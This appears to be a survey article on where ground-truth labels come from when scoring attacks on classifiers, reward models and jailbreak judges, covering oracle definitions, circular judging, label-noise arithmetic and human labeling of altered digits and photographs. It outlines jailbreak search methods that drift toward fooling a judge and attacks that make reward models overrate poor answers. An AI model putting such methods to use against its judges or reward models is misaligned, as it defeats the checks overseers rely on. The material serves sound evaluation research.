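# The ground-truth labeling problem in attacks on learned classifiers and reward models

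## What counts as a successful attack on a classifier

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as images of handwritten digits into ten numerals, emails into spam and ordinary mail, or sentences into harmful and harmless ones. In machine learning, developers collect inputs with the right answers, called labels, and adjust a model until its outputs match the labels, rather than writing the sorting rule by hand. A related kind of model, the reward model, scores answers to a question by how good people would find them. Developers use the scores to train other models or to pick the best of several answers.

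An attack on a classifier or reward model is a search for inputs that the model gets wrong. Spammers attack filters to get their mail through, and researchers attack their own models to find the weak points first. Studies report the result as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts or test items that count as successful. To tell whether an attack succeeded, someone has to supply the right answer to compare with the model's output. An ordinary test set includes the right answers, but an attack produces new, often strange inputs that nobody has labeled yet. The ground-truth labeling problem concerns where those labels come from and how errors in them affect the ASR.

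### The definition and its missing ingredient

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write the general definition with the help of an imaginary labeler. Let $f$ be the classifier under attack, the target model. Let $O$ be an oracle: a function that returns the true label of any input, or the symbol $\bot$, "no label", for an input that belongs to none of the classes. An adversarial example is an input $x$ that an attacker has made so that

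$$f(x) \neq O(x).$$

For digits, $O$ stands for a person who looks at the image and either names a numeral or says that there isn't one. A digit classifier has to output a numeral even for a patch of static, so a literal reading of the definition makes every patch of static an adversarial example. Tramèr and colleagues require a robust classifier to agree with $O$ only on inputs to which $O$ assigns a class. This is sensible because an input with no true label can't be misclassified.

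Nobody has $O$, since a program that computed it would already do the classifier's job perfectly. According to the same paper, the definition "has proven difficult to work with" for this reason. Most image studies instead make small changes to an already labeled image and assume that the old label still holds. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe image attacks as the easy case, where success meant a small change and a misclassification. It was easy because researchers could use this assumption in place of $O$. They have no such assumption for the free text that language models produce. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often ask another language model to judge whether a text is harmful, and Rando and colleagues call the result circular.

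For a reward model, the error is one of order. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, under a statistical model that goes back to Bradley and Terry (1952). If $r(x,a)$ is the score of answer $a$ to question $x$, the model's probability that people prefer $a$ to $b$ is

$$\sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

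A lead of 2 points gives a probability of about 88%, and a lead of 0 gives 50%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so a single score is never right or wrong by itself. An attack succeeds when

$$r(x,a) > r(x,b) \quad \text{although } b \text{ is the better answer.}$$

This is the oracle definition applied to pairs of answers. The input is the pair, the output is the higher-scoring answer, and $\bot$ covers pairs in which neither answer is better.

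In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) start from a pair of answers that people have already ranked and look for a new variant of one of them. A variant of the good answer exposes a failure if it scores below the original bad one, and a variant of the bad answer does so if it scores above the original good one. The variant must also remain unambiguously good or bad, like the answer it came from. The scores are trivial to check, but checking this last requirement takes an oracle. Pathmanathan and Huang meet it by generating the variants with a language model that already tends to write good (or bad) answers. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) relies on a looser assumption. Its attack finds answers that outscore ordinary ones but look unlike the training data, treats them as "likely low quality", and trains the next reward model to rank them lower.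 If some of those answers were in fact good, the new model learns to rank good answers too low.

### Who attacks and who judges

An attack study involves four roles, and much confusion comes from treating two of them as one. The attacker, a person or a program, produces inputs, and the target model responds to them. During the search, an in-loop judge may flag attempts that look promising for the attacker. Afterwards, a final judge or a group of human labelers decides which attempts count as successes in the attack success rate (ASR). A judge here is a learned model that classifies attempts as successful or not, so it can also make errors.

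*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the judges used in jailbreak research from the true criterion for success. Jailbreaks are attacks that get a language model to comply with requests it should refuse. A judge $J_0$ helps to construct the attack, and a judge $J$, which may be the same one, scores it. Researchers want to draw conclusions about the "oracle" success criterion $s$, but they can seldom consult it, so they observe $J$ instead.

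If $J_0$ and $J$ are the same model, any error that helps an attempt survive the search also helps it count as a success. This is called circular evaluation, a term that also covers a judge that shares the target model's errors but did not guide the search. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) sorts attack methods by how exposed they are to this problem. GCG-REINFORCE uses the judge's verdicts in the optimization, so the search can drift toward whatever the judge gets wrong. Best-of-N only draws many responses, up to 10,000 per request in that study, and keeps the one the judge rates most harmful. Both methods favor attempts that fool the judge, although neither is designed to do so.

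Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, recommend using an independent final judge where possible and disclosing any overlap in roles where it isn't. In their own experiments, one language model, Qwen3-30B, paraphrased requests for one attack, judged the intermediate steps of another, and scored the final results of all the attacks. In a third attack, the target model rewrote the requests used against it and judged whether it had refused. The researchers acknowledge that Qwen3-30B's overlapping roles may have affected the final evaluation.

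*Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of attacks on software agents, used one judge to build its test cases and another for the final evaluation, and had people check a sample of each judge's verdicts. The reviewers agreed with the first judge on 94% of the sampled verdicts and with the second on 98%. In every disagreement, the judge had recorded a success when the required effect had not occurred. The unsampled cases may include a few missed successes, but for these judges the attack success rate was more likely too high than too low.

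### Real, false and missed successes

Studies have no access to the true label, so every study uses a reference label instead, which may come from people, a rule or a model. This label may be wrong, so a study can miscount whether an attempt succeeded. The table uses the example of a filter that should block harmful text and an attacker who wants to get harmful text through.

| Target model's output | True label | Reference label | In the study's count | In fact |
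|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmless | harmful | harmful | success | real success |
| harmless | harmless | harmful | success | false success |
| harmless | harmful | harmless | failure | missed success |
| harmless | harmless | harmless | failure | no error |
| harmless | none | harmful | success | false success, as there was no answer to get wrong |

An attacker who wants to get harmful content through has failed whenever the filter outputs "harmful", regardless of how the input is labeled. The same reasoning applies to an attacker who wants false alarms, with "harmful" and "harmless" swapped.

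False successes and missed successes affect results differently. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports each judge's false positive rate because false positives directly inflate the measured ASR, and it separately reports recall, the share of real successes that the judge finds. Readers of a published ASR most need to know the judge's precision, the share of counted successes that are real. The two kinds of error can also cancel. If a judge counts twenty false successes and misses twenty real ones, the ASR is correct but the list of successful attacks is partly wrong, and a new filter trained on that list inherits the errors.

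### What "true label" can mean

So far we have assumed that each input has a true label, even if that label is hard to determine. This assumption holds better for some tasks than for others.

Sometimes a procedure can settle whether an attack succeeded. In *Defense-as-Skill*, human checkers compared a record of the agent's actions with a stated target for each attack, and they did not count an attack as successful if the agent had only read malicious content. A labeler can misread such a record, but whether the attack met its target is still a matter of fact.

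More often people apply a written rule. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a filter to block story sentences in which someone gets hurt. They told labelers to count a sentence if, on the most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or showed an earlier one to be worse than expected. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death counted. Another team could have defined injury differently. Where a law or company policy applies, Chouldechova and colleagues similarly describe $s$ as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks the stated policy. They add that precision alone is of little use. For example, labelers would always agree on a rule that any response containing the word "hibiscus" is undesirable, but the rule wouldn't identify harmful responses.

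Two groups of labelers can disagree about whether an attack succeeded without either being wrong, because they may be following different rules. Under the guideline in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026), step-by-step compliance with a request about weapons or hacking counts as a success even if the steps would not work, but a fake news story counts only if it could plausibly do harm. The labelers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* graded intent and compliance on a five-point scale, whatever the subject. If a model asked for fake news writes a story too absurd for anyone to believe, the attack probably fails under the first standard and succeeds under the second.

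Other tasks, such as recognizing digits, have no rule that determines the true label, so the label is whatever readers agree on. Tramèr and colleagues therefore replaced the oracle in their experiments with a panel of people and accepted a new label for an altered digit only if at least 70% of the panel gave it. For some images, no numeral reached 70%. This threshold is a convention, and a stricter one would lower the number of successes even with the same images and panel.

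Written rules and panels both depend on what the labelers can recognize. Wan and colleagues noticed while labeling that a programmer can tell whether code would run but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. One of them assigned all the labels, which they treat as one explicit reference rather than ground truth. Rando and colleagues likewise note that non-experts can hardly assess bomb-making instructions.

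### Mistaken labels and questions without an answer

Two labelers may disagree about an input because one of them made a mistake or because the task definition does not determine the correct label. Label noise refers to mistakes in the reference labels of inputs that have a true label. An input is indeterminate if careful labelers can disagree about it without either making a mistake.

Adding labelers reduces noise. If three people each mislabel 5% of inputs, and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong on about 0.7%. On an indeterminate input, however, extra votes only measure how opinion divides. In tests by Ziegler and colleagues, one sentence that got past a filter had a character greet a friend with "You didn't look so good last time I saw you." The researchers thought illness or injury was the most natural reading, but added that the friend could also have been drunk.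 More labelers could not settle which reading is correct. An "unsure" option lets a study set such cases aside. With only "yes" and "no", each one counts as either a success or a failure, and the ASR varies with the labelers' habits.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement between two judges does not establish that either is wrong, since they may use different definitions of success, or use the same one and make different errors. Wan and colleagues give examples of both differing definitions and errors. When asked for fake news, a model wrote a silly story about pirates, which two safety classifiers flagged for violence and two other judges treated as parody. That looks like a difference in definition. One of the two classifiers also flagged plain refusals because they mentioned bombs, which is an error because refusing to help with a bomb is not a successful attack under any definition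 of harm. Results can also differ because of the threshold for success. A judge that grades harm from 1 to 5 yields one attack success rate if grade 3 is enough and another if only grade 5 counts. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* made a similar choice for its human labels, counting "partially successful" attempts as successes.

### Why a search for rare errors collects labeling errors

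If the target model is rarely wrong, a labeling error rate of even a fraction of a percent can produce more apparent errors than the model actually makes.

Suppose a filter has to block harmful inputs. A share $p$ of all inputs is harmful, and the filter misses a share $m$ of those. It passes a share $s$ of the harmless ones, as it should, and blocks the rest by excess of caution. Labelers then read everything. They wrongly mark a share $a$ of the harmless inputs as harmful and overlook a share $b$ of the harmful ones. An apparent miss is an input that the filter passed and the labelers marked harmful. Real misses enter this group at the rate $pm(1-b)$: the input is harmful, the filter misses it, and the labelers don't. Labeling errors enter at the rate $(1-p)sa$: the input is harmless, the filter rightly passes it, and the labelers mark it wrongly. The real share of apparent misses is therefore

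$$\frac{pm(1-b)}{pm(1-b) + (1-p)sa}.$$

Take 100,000 inputs, with $p = 2.4\%$, $m = 0.1\%$, $s = 75\%$, $a = 0.2\%$ and $b = 0$. These numbers are illustrative. There are 2,400 harmful inputs, of which the filter misses 2.4 on average. Of the 97,600 harmless inputs it passes 73,200, and the labelers wrongly mark 0.2% of those, about 146. Fewer than two in a hundred apparent misses are real. A worse filter would have given a cleaner result:

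| Filter's miss rate $m$ | Real misses | Labeling errors | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 240 | 146 | 62% |
| 1% | 24 | 146 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 2.4 | 146 | 1.6% |

Improving the filter reduces real misses without reducing labeling errors. Past a certain point, most of the apparent misses are labelers' mistakes, so further improvements no longer show in the count.

The calculation assumes that, once the true label is fixed, the labelers' errors are independent of the filter's verdict. In practice the two will be related. Labelers and the filter may both wrongly flag a harmless sentence about sword practice. Many of the wrong labels then fall on inputs that the filter has blocked, and the real share is higher than the formula gives. Both may also miss an injury that the text only hints at. That raises $b$ for the inputs that matter, those the filter lets through, and lowers the real share.

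The experiment by Ziergler and colleagues offers a rough check, since $p$, $m$ and $s$ above are close to its figures. Its test set held 100,033 story snippets, 2.4% of them labeled injurious. The first filter missed 2 of those 2,447 and blocked 25.5% of the rest. Two labelers read each snippet and disagreed on 391, or 0.39%, about what one would expect if each erred independently on 0.2%. The made-up value of $a$ is therefore plausible for a single reading. If the final labels had contained independent errors at that rate, each of the study's four filters should have shown well over a hundred apparent misses, but each showed two or three. So at most about 3 in 100,000 of the harmless snippets that the first filter passed can have been wrongly labeled injurious. A third reader had settled every disagreement, which must have removed many errors, and some of the remaining errors were probably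 among the blocked snippets, but the data do not show how much each contributed to the low counts.

These were ordinary snippets drawn at random. A deliberate attack raises $p$ and $m$ in the set under study, as intended, which makes real misses more common. It also tends to push inputs toward the edge of the task definition, where labels are least reliable. In the same study, the rate of disagreement between labelers rose from 0.39% to 10.2% when people rewrote snippets to get them past the filters.

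A judge's false positives accumulate over repeated attempts when a study counts a request as broken if any one of many responses passes the judge. Nguyen and colleagues consider a hypothetical judge that wrongly accepts 1% of unsuccessful responses, again with independent errors. Over 50 responses to one request, the chance of at least one false success is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39.5%, and the study would report that ASR even though the attack never worked.

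Carefully rereading the inputs counted as successes removes most of the false ones, and in the worked example this means checking only about 149 of 100,000 inputs. It does not find harmful inputs that both the filter and the labelers missed, because these are mixed in with tens of thousands of harmless ones that nobody rereads.

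## Image attacks that assume the true label stays the same

Most image studies give a slightly altered image the same label as the original instead of asking anyone to look at it. This works as long as the alteration is too small to change what the image shows, so researchers limit the measured distance between the two images.

### Distances and robust error

A grayscale image is a list of numbers, one per pixel, which run here from 0 for black to 1 for white. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is a list of 784 numbers. If $x$ is the original and $x^*$ the altered image, then $\delta = x^* - x$ lists the change to every pixel. Two common ways to measure the size of $\delta$ are

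$$\|\delta\|_0 = \text{the number of pixels with } \delta_i \neq 0, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The L0 distance is the number of pixels changed, regardless of how much each one changes. Under an L0 limit of 25, an attacker can turn 25 pixels of a 784-pixel image from black to white but must leave the rest unchanged. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel. Under an L-infinity limit of 0.3, the attacker can alter every pixel, but a black pixel can get no brighter than 0.3 and a white one no darker than 0.7.

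With a distance and a limit $\varepsilon$, researchers can write down the quantity that most defenses try to reduce, the robust error of a classifier $f$:

$$L_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\Big].$$

The term in braces is 1 if the model's output for the altered image differs from the old label $y$, and 0 otherwise. The maximum selects the most damaging alteration within the limit, and the expectation averages over test images. Robust accuracy is one minus the robust error. A real attack tries only some of the allowed alterations, so it can underestimate the robust error. Some defenses therefore come with a certificate, a proof that no allowed alteration of a given image can change the model's output.

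The general definition of an adversarial example compares the model's output with the oracle's label for the altered image, $O(x+\delta)$, while robust error compares the output with the original image's label, $y$. These agree only if $O(x+\delta)=y$ for every alteration within the limit.

### Missed and false successes

If an allowed alteration turns a 3 into a 5, the way robust error miscounts the result depends on the target model's output. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of adversarial example, both made by altering, within the limit, an image $x$ that the model classifies correctly. In a sensitivity adversarial example, the model's output changes, $f(x^*)\neq f(x)$, and researchers assume that the true label stays the same. In an invariance adversarial example, the output stays the same, $f(x^*)=f(x)$, but the true label changes to another class, $O(x^*)\neq O(x)$ and $O(x^*)\neq\bot$.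 Robust error counts only changes in output, so it leaves out every invariance adversarial example.

| True label of the altered image | Model's output | Study's count | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| the old one | changes | success | real success |
| the old one | stays | failure | no error |
| a new one | stays | failure | missed success |
| a new one | changes to the new label | success | false success |
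| none | changes | success | false success |

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple classifier that does well on robust error but can miss obvious changes. It rounds every pixel to black or white, with the cut at 0.5, and then passes the result to an ordinary neural network. Nearly all MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so alterations smaller than 0.5 rarely survive the rounding, and the classifier is very robust under the L-infinity distance. But an attacker can use gray strokes to make a 1 look like a 4 to a person. The rounding removes the strokes, so the classifier still outputs 1. In the extreme case, a classifier that outputs the same digit for every image is useless, even though no alteration can change its output.

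### Why a better distance is as hard to find as a perfect classifier

One might hope to avoid both errors with a distance that matches human perception more closely. Tramèr and colleagues define what a perfect match would require. A distance is aligned with the oracle if, for any image $x$ with true label $y$, every image $x_1$ with the same label is closer to $x$ than any image $x_2$ with a different one:

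$$\text{dist}(x,x_1) < \text{dist}(x,x_2).$$

The usual distances do not reliably separate changes that alter a photograph's true label from changes that preserve it. Jacobsen and colleagues altered a photograph of a tennis ball in two ways and measured both by the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Replacing the ball with a strawberry gave a distance of 23.2, while an alteration that people could hardly see gave 24.3. The researchers call the strawberry image ambiguous because it contains two objects, but a small distance can also accompany a change of label whenever the object that determines the label is small, since painting over it changes few pixels.

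Their later paper, with Tramèr as first author, proves that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with the oracle. The proof uses nearest-neighbor classification, which gives a new image the label of the most similar labeled example. Suppose somebody has an aligned distance for digits and one labeled image of each of the ten numerals. If a new image is truly a 3, alignment guarantees that it is closer to the example 3 than to the other nine, so the nearest example has the right label. The same is true of every image that has a true label, so the distance and the ten examples together make a perfect digit classifier. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can build an aligned distance by setting the distance between two images to 0 if they have the same label and 1 if they don't.

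The lemma concerns alignment over all images, so it leaves room for a limit small enough that no allowed alteration changes a label. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest alteration that turns $x$ into a different class:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : O(x+\delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}.$$

If the attack limit $\varepsilon$ is below $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the distance from $x$ to the nearest image of another class, no allowed change can turn the image into another class, though a change may still leave it without a label. But where the distance isn't aligned with the true labels, some images with the old label can lie further away than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, and robustness up to $\varepsilon$ does not protect the model on those. If $\varepsilon$ is above $\varepsilon^*(x)$, a model that is robust up to $\varepsilon$ has to be wrong about the nearest image of another class. Jacobsen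 and colleagues also found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, which makes it hard to choose one limit for a whole dataset.

### What people saw in the altered digits

Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that tries to change the digit in an image, to find out how often the old label stays correct within the limits researchers were using. For each test image, the program searches the training set for the closest image of a different digit, after small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then alters the test image toward that neighbor as far as the limit allows. In the L0 version, it copies only the groups of pixels that seem to matter. At this stage the researchers used a generative image model to score how plausible each candidate was as an image of the new digit, instead of checking every one by eye. One of the researchers also altered randomly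 chosen test digits by hand in a pixel editor.

The final labels came from 40 people, who each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image gave it the same new label. This decision didn't involve a classifier, so the results measure how often the true label changes but don't yet measure any target model's behavior.

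| Distance limit | Made by | Images with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| unaltered | – | 0% |
| L0 | program | 55% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | program | 21% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | program | 37% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | hand | 88% |

The labelers also labeled 100 unaltered digits as a check. They all agreed on 98, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two, so careless labeling can't explain the new labels for the altered digits. The successful L0 alterations changed about 26 pixels on average, or roughly 3% of the image.

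At an L-infinity limit of 0.4, an attacker can raise a black pixel to 0.4 and lower a white one to 0.6, which reduces the contrast between them from 1 to 0.2. At 0.5, the attacker could turn every image the same uniform gray. This makes the high rate for handmade images less surprising. The program found far fewer label changes at the same limit, so its 37% is better read as a minimum for the share of labels an attacker could change.

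The text reports 55 L0 images with an agreed new label, 34 with an agreed old label, and 18 with no agreement, which makes 107 out of 100. The 2019 paper on the same study gives 48 instead of 55, which brings the total to 100, but its table of success rates also gives 55%. For the L-infinity limit of 0.3, its text gives 14 and its table 21%. Both papers later sort the images by the most common label, without the 70% requirement. The larger figures may come from that looser rule, in which case seven images in each set would count as label changes under the looser rule and as undecided under the stricter one. Neither paper confirms this. The choice of rule barely affects the L0 result, but at 0.3 the looser rule would raise the success rate by half.

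### Which models missed the change

Tramèr and colleagues then ran several classifiers on the images whose label had changed and compared the outputs with the new human labels. On the L0 images, an undefended network agreed with people 80% of the time, and five networks with defenses against small alterations agreed 27–58% of the time. On the L-infinity images, the undefended network agreed on 33% and the defended networks on 0–19% at the limit of 0.3. At 0.4, the figures were 51% and 8–27%. These figures don't estimate overall accuracy because they cover only images whose label changed, so a model that always keeps its old output would score 0%.

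The size of the gap depends on the undefended network chosen for comparison. In the 2019 paper, the undefended network agreed with people on only 54% of the L0 images, slightly less often than two of the five defended networks did. Tramèr and colleagues provide stronger evidence with a series of models trained in the same way for different L-infinity limits between 0 and 0.4. Models trained for larger limits agreed with people less often on the changed digits, and even those trained for limits below 0.1 did worse than an undefended model.

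*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) reports the same trade-off in a different network. On 100 handmade digits from the earlier study, the network agreed with the human labels 80.0% of the time before it was trained against small alterations and 57.9% afterwards. The training raised its accuracy under an L-infinity attack from 0% to 88.9%.

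A model can ignore changes that turn one digit into another and still do well on the ordinary test set. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to how clean MNIST is. Its digits are centered, straightened and almost purely black and white, so the test set contains few or no images halfway between two digits. A model can also rely on features that happen to work in MNIST. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 there, and changes of up to 0.4 leave it intact, but it is presumably of little use for recognizing handwritten digits in general. When the researchers added rotated and shifted digits to the training images, the defended models agreed with people more often, though still less often than the undefended network.

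### A correct proof about the old label

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues published a defense with a proof that the model keeps the correct label on at least 87% of MNIST test images under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues tested this model on their own images, all within that limit. On the 100 images altered by the program, the model's output matched the old label 96% of the time, as the proof would suggest, but matched the new human labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade images, it agreed with people only 12% of the time.

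The paper puts the model's agreement with people on the program's images at 60% in the introduction and 63% in the results section. The 63% figure is better supported, because people kept the old label on 63 of the 100 images, and a model that always kept the old label would agree with them on exactly those. But the model departed from the old label on 4 images, so the agreement could be anywhere from 59% to 67%, depending on which images these were, and 60% is still possible. The paper gives only one figure for the handmade images, and it is consistent with 88% of their labels having changed.

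The proof is correct. It guarantees that $f(x+\delta)=y$ for the certified images, but it doesn't establish that $y is still the right answer, which the oracle determines. If the true label has changed, the certificate guarantees that the model is wrong.

Let $c$ be the share of test images with a certificate and $q$ the share that an allowed alteration can turn into a different digit. At least $c+q-1$ of all images are in both groups, and an attacker can force an error on each of them. With $c=0.87$ and $q=0.88$, that is at least 75% of the test set, so robust accuracy measured against the true label would be at most 25%. The value of $q$ comes from only 50 images, and its usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 94%. At the low end, an attacker could still force errors on at least 63% of the test set. Raising $c$ without lowering the limit on alterations reduces the maximum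 robust accuracy further.

### When the program also supplies the label

Tramèr and colleagues used human labels to score the models, so their results don't depend on the program labeling its images correctly. Rauter and colleagues wanted to train on such images, which requires a label for each one. They compared the program's labels with labels from a group of ten people. The program gave each new image the label of the image it had started from. The people labeled 500 of the program's images, and the most common answer for each became its label. Rauter and colleagues conclude that the program "does not correctly determine the labels".

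The number of wrong labels isn't reported, but training on the program's labels did one network great harm. This network had learned ordinary MNIST digits and started with 99.9% accuracy on unaltered test images. After further training on 500 images with the program's labels, its accuracy fell to 7.9%, which is worse than guessing. With human labels, it fell only to 95.0%. On the handmade digits, its agreement with people fell from 80.0% to 25.9% with the program's labels and to 77.9% with human labels. A second network, which had already been trained against small alterations, still scored 92.0% on unaltered digits after training with the program's labels. Because the same labels did far less harm to the second network, the 7.9% can't be used to measure how many labels were wrong.

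The program has no good rule for labeling an altered image. The starting image's label is wrong whenever the alteration succeeds in changing the digit, and the target digit is wrong whenever it fails. With success rates like those for the L0 images in the earlier study, either rule would mislabel roughly half the images. Choosing the right label for a particular image requires knowing whether the alteration worked, and the researchers needed people to judge that.

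### Photographs that no longer fit their labels

MNIST is an unusually easy collection, and a limit of 0.4 is generous. Tramèr and colleagues expected the same problem with photographs but thought it would stay hidden until researchers could train models on them with more than negligible robustness. For CIFAR-10, which contains small color photographs in ten classes such as horse, ship and truck, they cited evidence that L-infinity alterations of 25/255 could fool people and that 32/255 was enough to blend one class into another. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is much lower, at 8/255, which means that no color value may change by more than 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale computers use to store colors.

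Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that labels can change even at this limit. They trained a model that set a record at the time, with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, which left 2,629 failures among the 10,000 test images. Three people and GPT-4 then labeled the attacked versions of the images the model got wrong. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not.

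In about 39% of the invalid images, which the paper calls deceptive, the model and most of the people gave the same answer, and it differed from the original label. For example, the attack had made a horse look like a dog, and the model labeled it a dog. If the people are right, each of these is a false success, because the model's output matches what the image now shows. The rest were ambiguous, with no clear object of any class, so they had no correct label. The old labels therefore led to false successes here, whereas in the digit study they led to missed ones. If the validity rule is right, only 72% of the attack's counted successes were real.

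Attacks on robust models seem especially likely to change the true label. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a finding by Gaziv and colleagues that altered images fool people more easily if the attacked network has first been made robust. A fragile network may change its output because of a faint pattern that people ignore. If a network has learned to ignore such patterns too, an attacker has to change features that people also use.

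The paper proposes removing the invalid images from the benchmark, which raises the model's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Some of this rise follows from the procedure, because the researchers looked for invalid images only among the model's failures, and removing failures can't lower accuracy. The list of invalid images also depends on the model, because an attack on a different model would alter the same photographs differently. Nobody labeled the 7,371 attacked images on which the model was counted as correct. If the attack changed the true label of some of them, the model's answers on those images were wrong, and counting them as errors would lower its accuracy.

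### How well people do on the attacked photographs

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would classify 90.46% of the 10,000 attacked test images correctly. This estimate assumes that people would be right on all 7,371 images that nobody labeled. Excluding those assumed answers leaves about 1,675 correct answers out of 2,629, or 64%. These 2,629 are the images that had fooled the model, and the paper reports that every person's accuracy on them was at least 21% lower than on the clean versions, with an average drop of 25%.

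If the reported drops are in percentage points, average accuracy on the clean versions of the 2,629 images was about 89%. A 25-point drop on these images means about 660 fewer correct answers, which lowers accuracy on the whole test set by only 6.6 points. By the same calculation, people would get about 97% of the full set right without an attack. The paper treats 90.46% as an upper bound on human accuracy, which is correct given the assumption about the unlabeled images.

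The attack did not cause every human error, either. The model got 6.32% of the test images wrong without an attack, so around 630 of its 2,629 failures needed no alteration. Some of these photographs may be hard to recognize at such a small size. The validity rule depends only on the labels people gave the attacked versions, so the 727 may include images that people could not recognize even before the attack.

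All three labelers belonged to the research team and knew the ten classes well. They worked at home or in their offices, in batches of 100 over several days, and could see their score after each batch. They had to choose one of the ten classes for every image and could express doubt only by marking their confidence as low, which makes it hard to tell an image with no true label from one whose label is difficult to see. The researchers acknowledge the small sample and put some of the images online as a quiz so that others could add labels.

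GPT-4 gave the original label for 1,160 of the 2,629 images, or 44%, well below the human average. A wrong answer from GPT-4 may mean that the object is gone or only that GPT-4 is poor at recognizing small, distorted pictures. A prompt that warned it about possible attacks improved its accuracy by about 5% in a preliminary test, but the researchers used a simpler one. Adding GPT-4's vote to their rule can't increase the number of invalid images, though, because a correct answer can supply the second vote that makes an image valid, and a wrong answer takes no votes away.

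The rule is also lenient because labelers can satisfy it by guessing. Four labelers guessing at random among ten classes would give at least two correct answers, enough for the image to count as valid, about 5% of the time. If an image looked equally like a dog and a horse, and each labeler picked one of the two at random, it would count as valid 69% of the time. The count of 727 may therefore leave out many ambiguous images. That is 7.3% of the test set, somewhat less than the paper's estimate of "roughly 10%" for attacked images whose original label no longer fits. The 10% comes from the average human error rate, which includes mistakes on valid images.

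### A ceiling near 90%

The paper's other argument that CIFAR-10 labels fail under attack uses no human labels. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of artificial training images and fitted a formula for the loss, a measure of error that training tries to reduce. For a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training images of perfect quality, the formula is

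$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

The first two terms shrink toward zero as the model and the training set grow, but $E$ stays constant, and the fit puts it at 0.48. The researchers convert loss to accuracy with a straight line fitted to their trained models, accuracy $= 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$. At a loss of 0.48, this gives a ceiling of about 90% under attack, close to the 90.46% they report for people. We would expect such a ceiling if a tenth of the attacked images no longer showed the labeled object, because no model could then give the old label except by chance.

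The match is less exact than it looks. The ceiling assumes that artificial images are as good as real ones, and the same calculation gives about 84% for one of the best image generators in the study. A second formula in the paper gives $E = 0.52$ for perfect images, which corresponds to about 87%. The fit also uses accuracies measured under a slightly weaker attack than AutoAttack, which makes them about one point higher. The best model reached only 74%, so any ceiling near 90% is extrapolated from well below it. By the paper's estimate, reaching human accuracy would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 high-end chips.

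The human figure may also change as models improve. It comes from attacks on one model, and if more robust models force attackers to make changes that people notice, people should agree with the old labels less often. The two estimates suggest that a noticeable share of the old labels no longer fit at 8/255, but they don't establish that the share is 10%.

Invalid images can also enter the training data. Developers usually make models robust by attacking the training images and teaching the model to keep the original labels. Bartoldson and colleagues applied the weaker attack used in training to a test image of a horse, and the result looked to people like either a horse or a dog. A model trained on such an image would still be taught to label it "horse". The researchers suggest removing such images from training as well, but their evidence of a problem in training is preliminary.

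## Text attacks checked by human readers

An image attack can keep the change to each pixel so small that people rarely notice it. Text attacks have no equivalent limit, because readers can see every changed word, and a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers tried two main ways of labeling attacked text. Some used a program to swap words, kept the original label, and relied on a learned similarity score as evidence that the meaning hadn't changed. Others paid people to write the attacks and paid other people to confirm the labels.

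### Word swaps and similarity scores

TextFooler, a program from 2019, is typical of the word-swap attacks. It ranks the words in a sentence by their importance to the classifier's output and replaces the important ones with close substitutes until the output changes. To find substitutes, it uses word vectors, lists of numbers that a model has learned from large amounts of text to represent words. The similarity of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

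$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 if they point in the same direction. A second model, called a sentence encoder, turns the whole original and the whole altered sentence into vectors for the same comparison. If both similarities are above a chosen minimum, the altered sentence keeps the old label.

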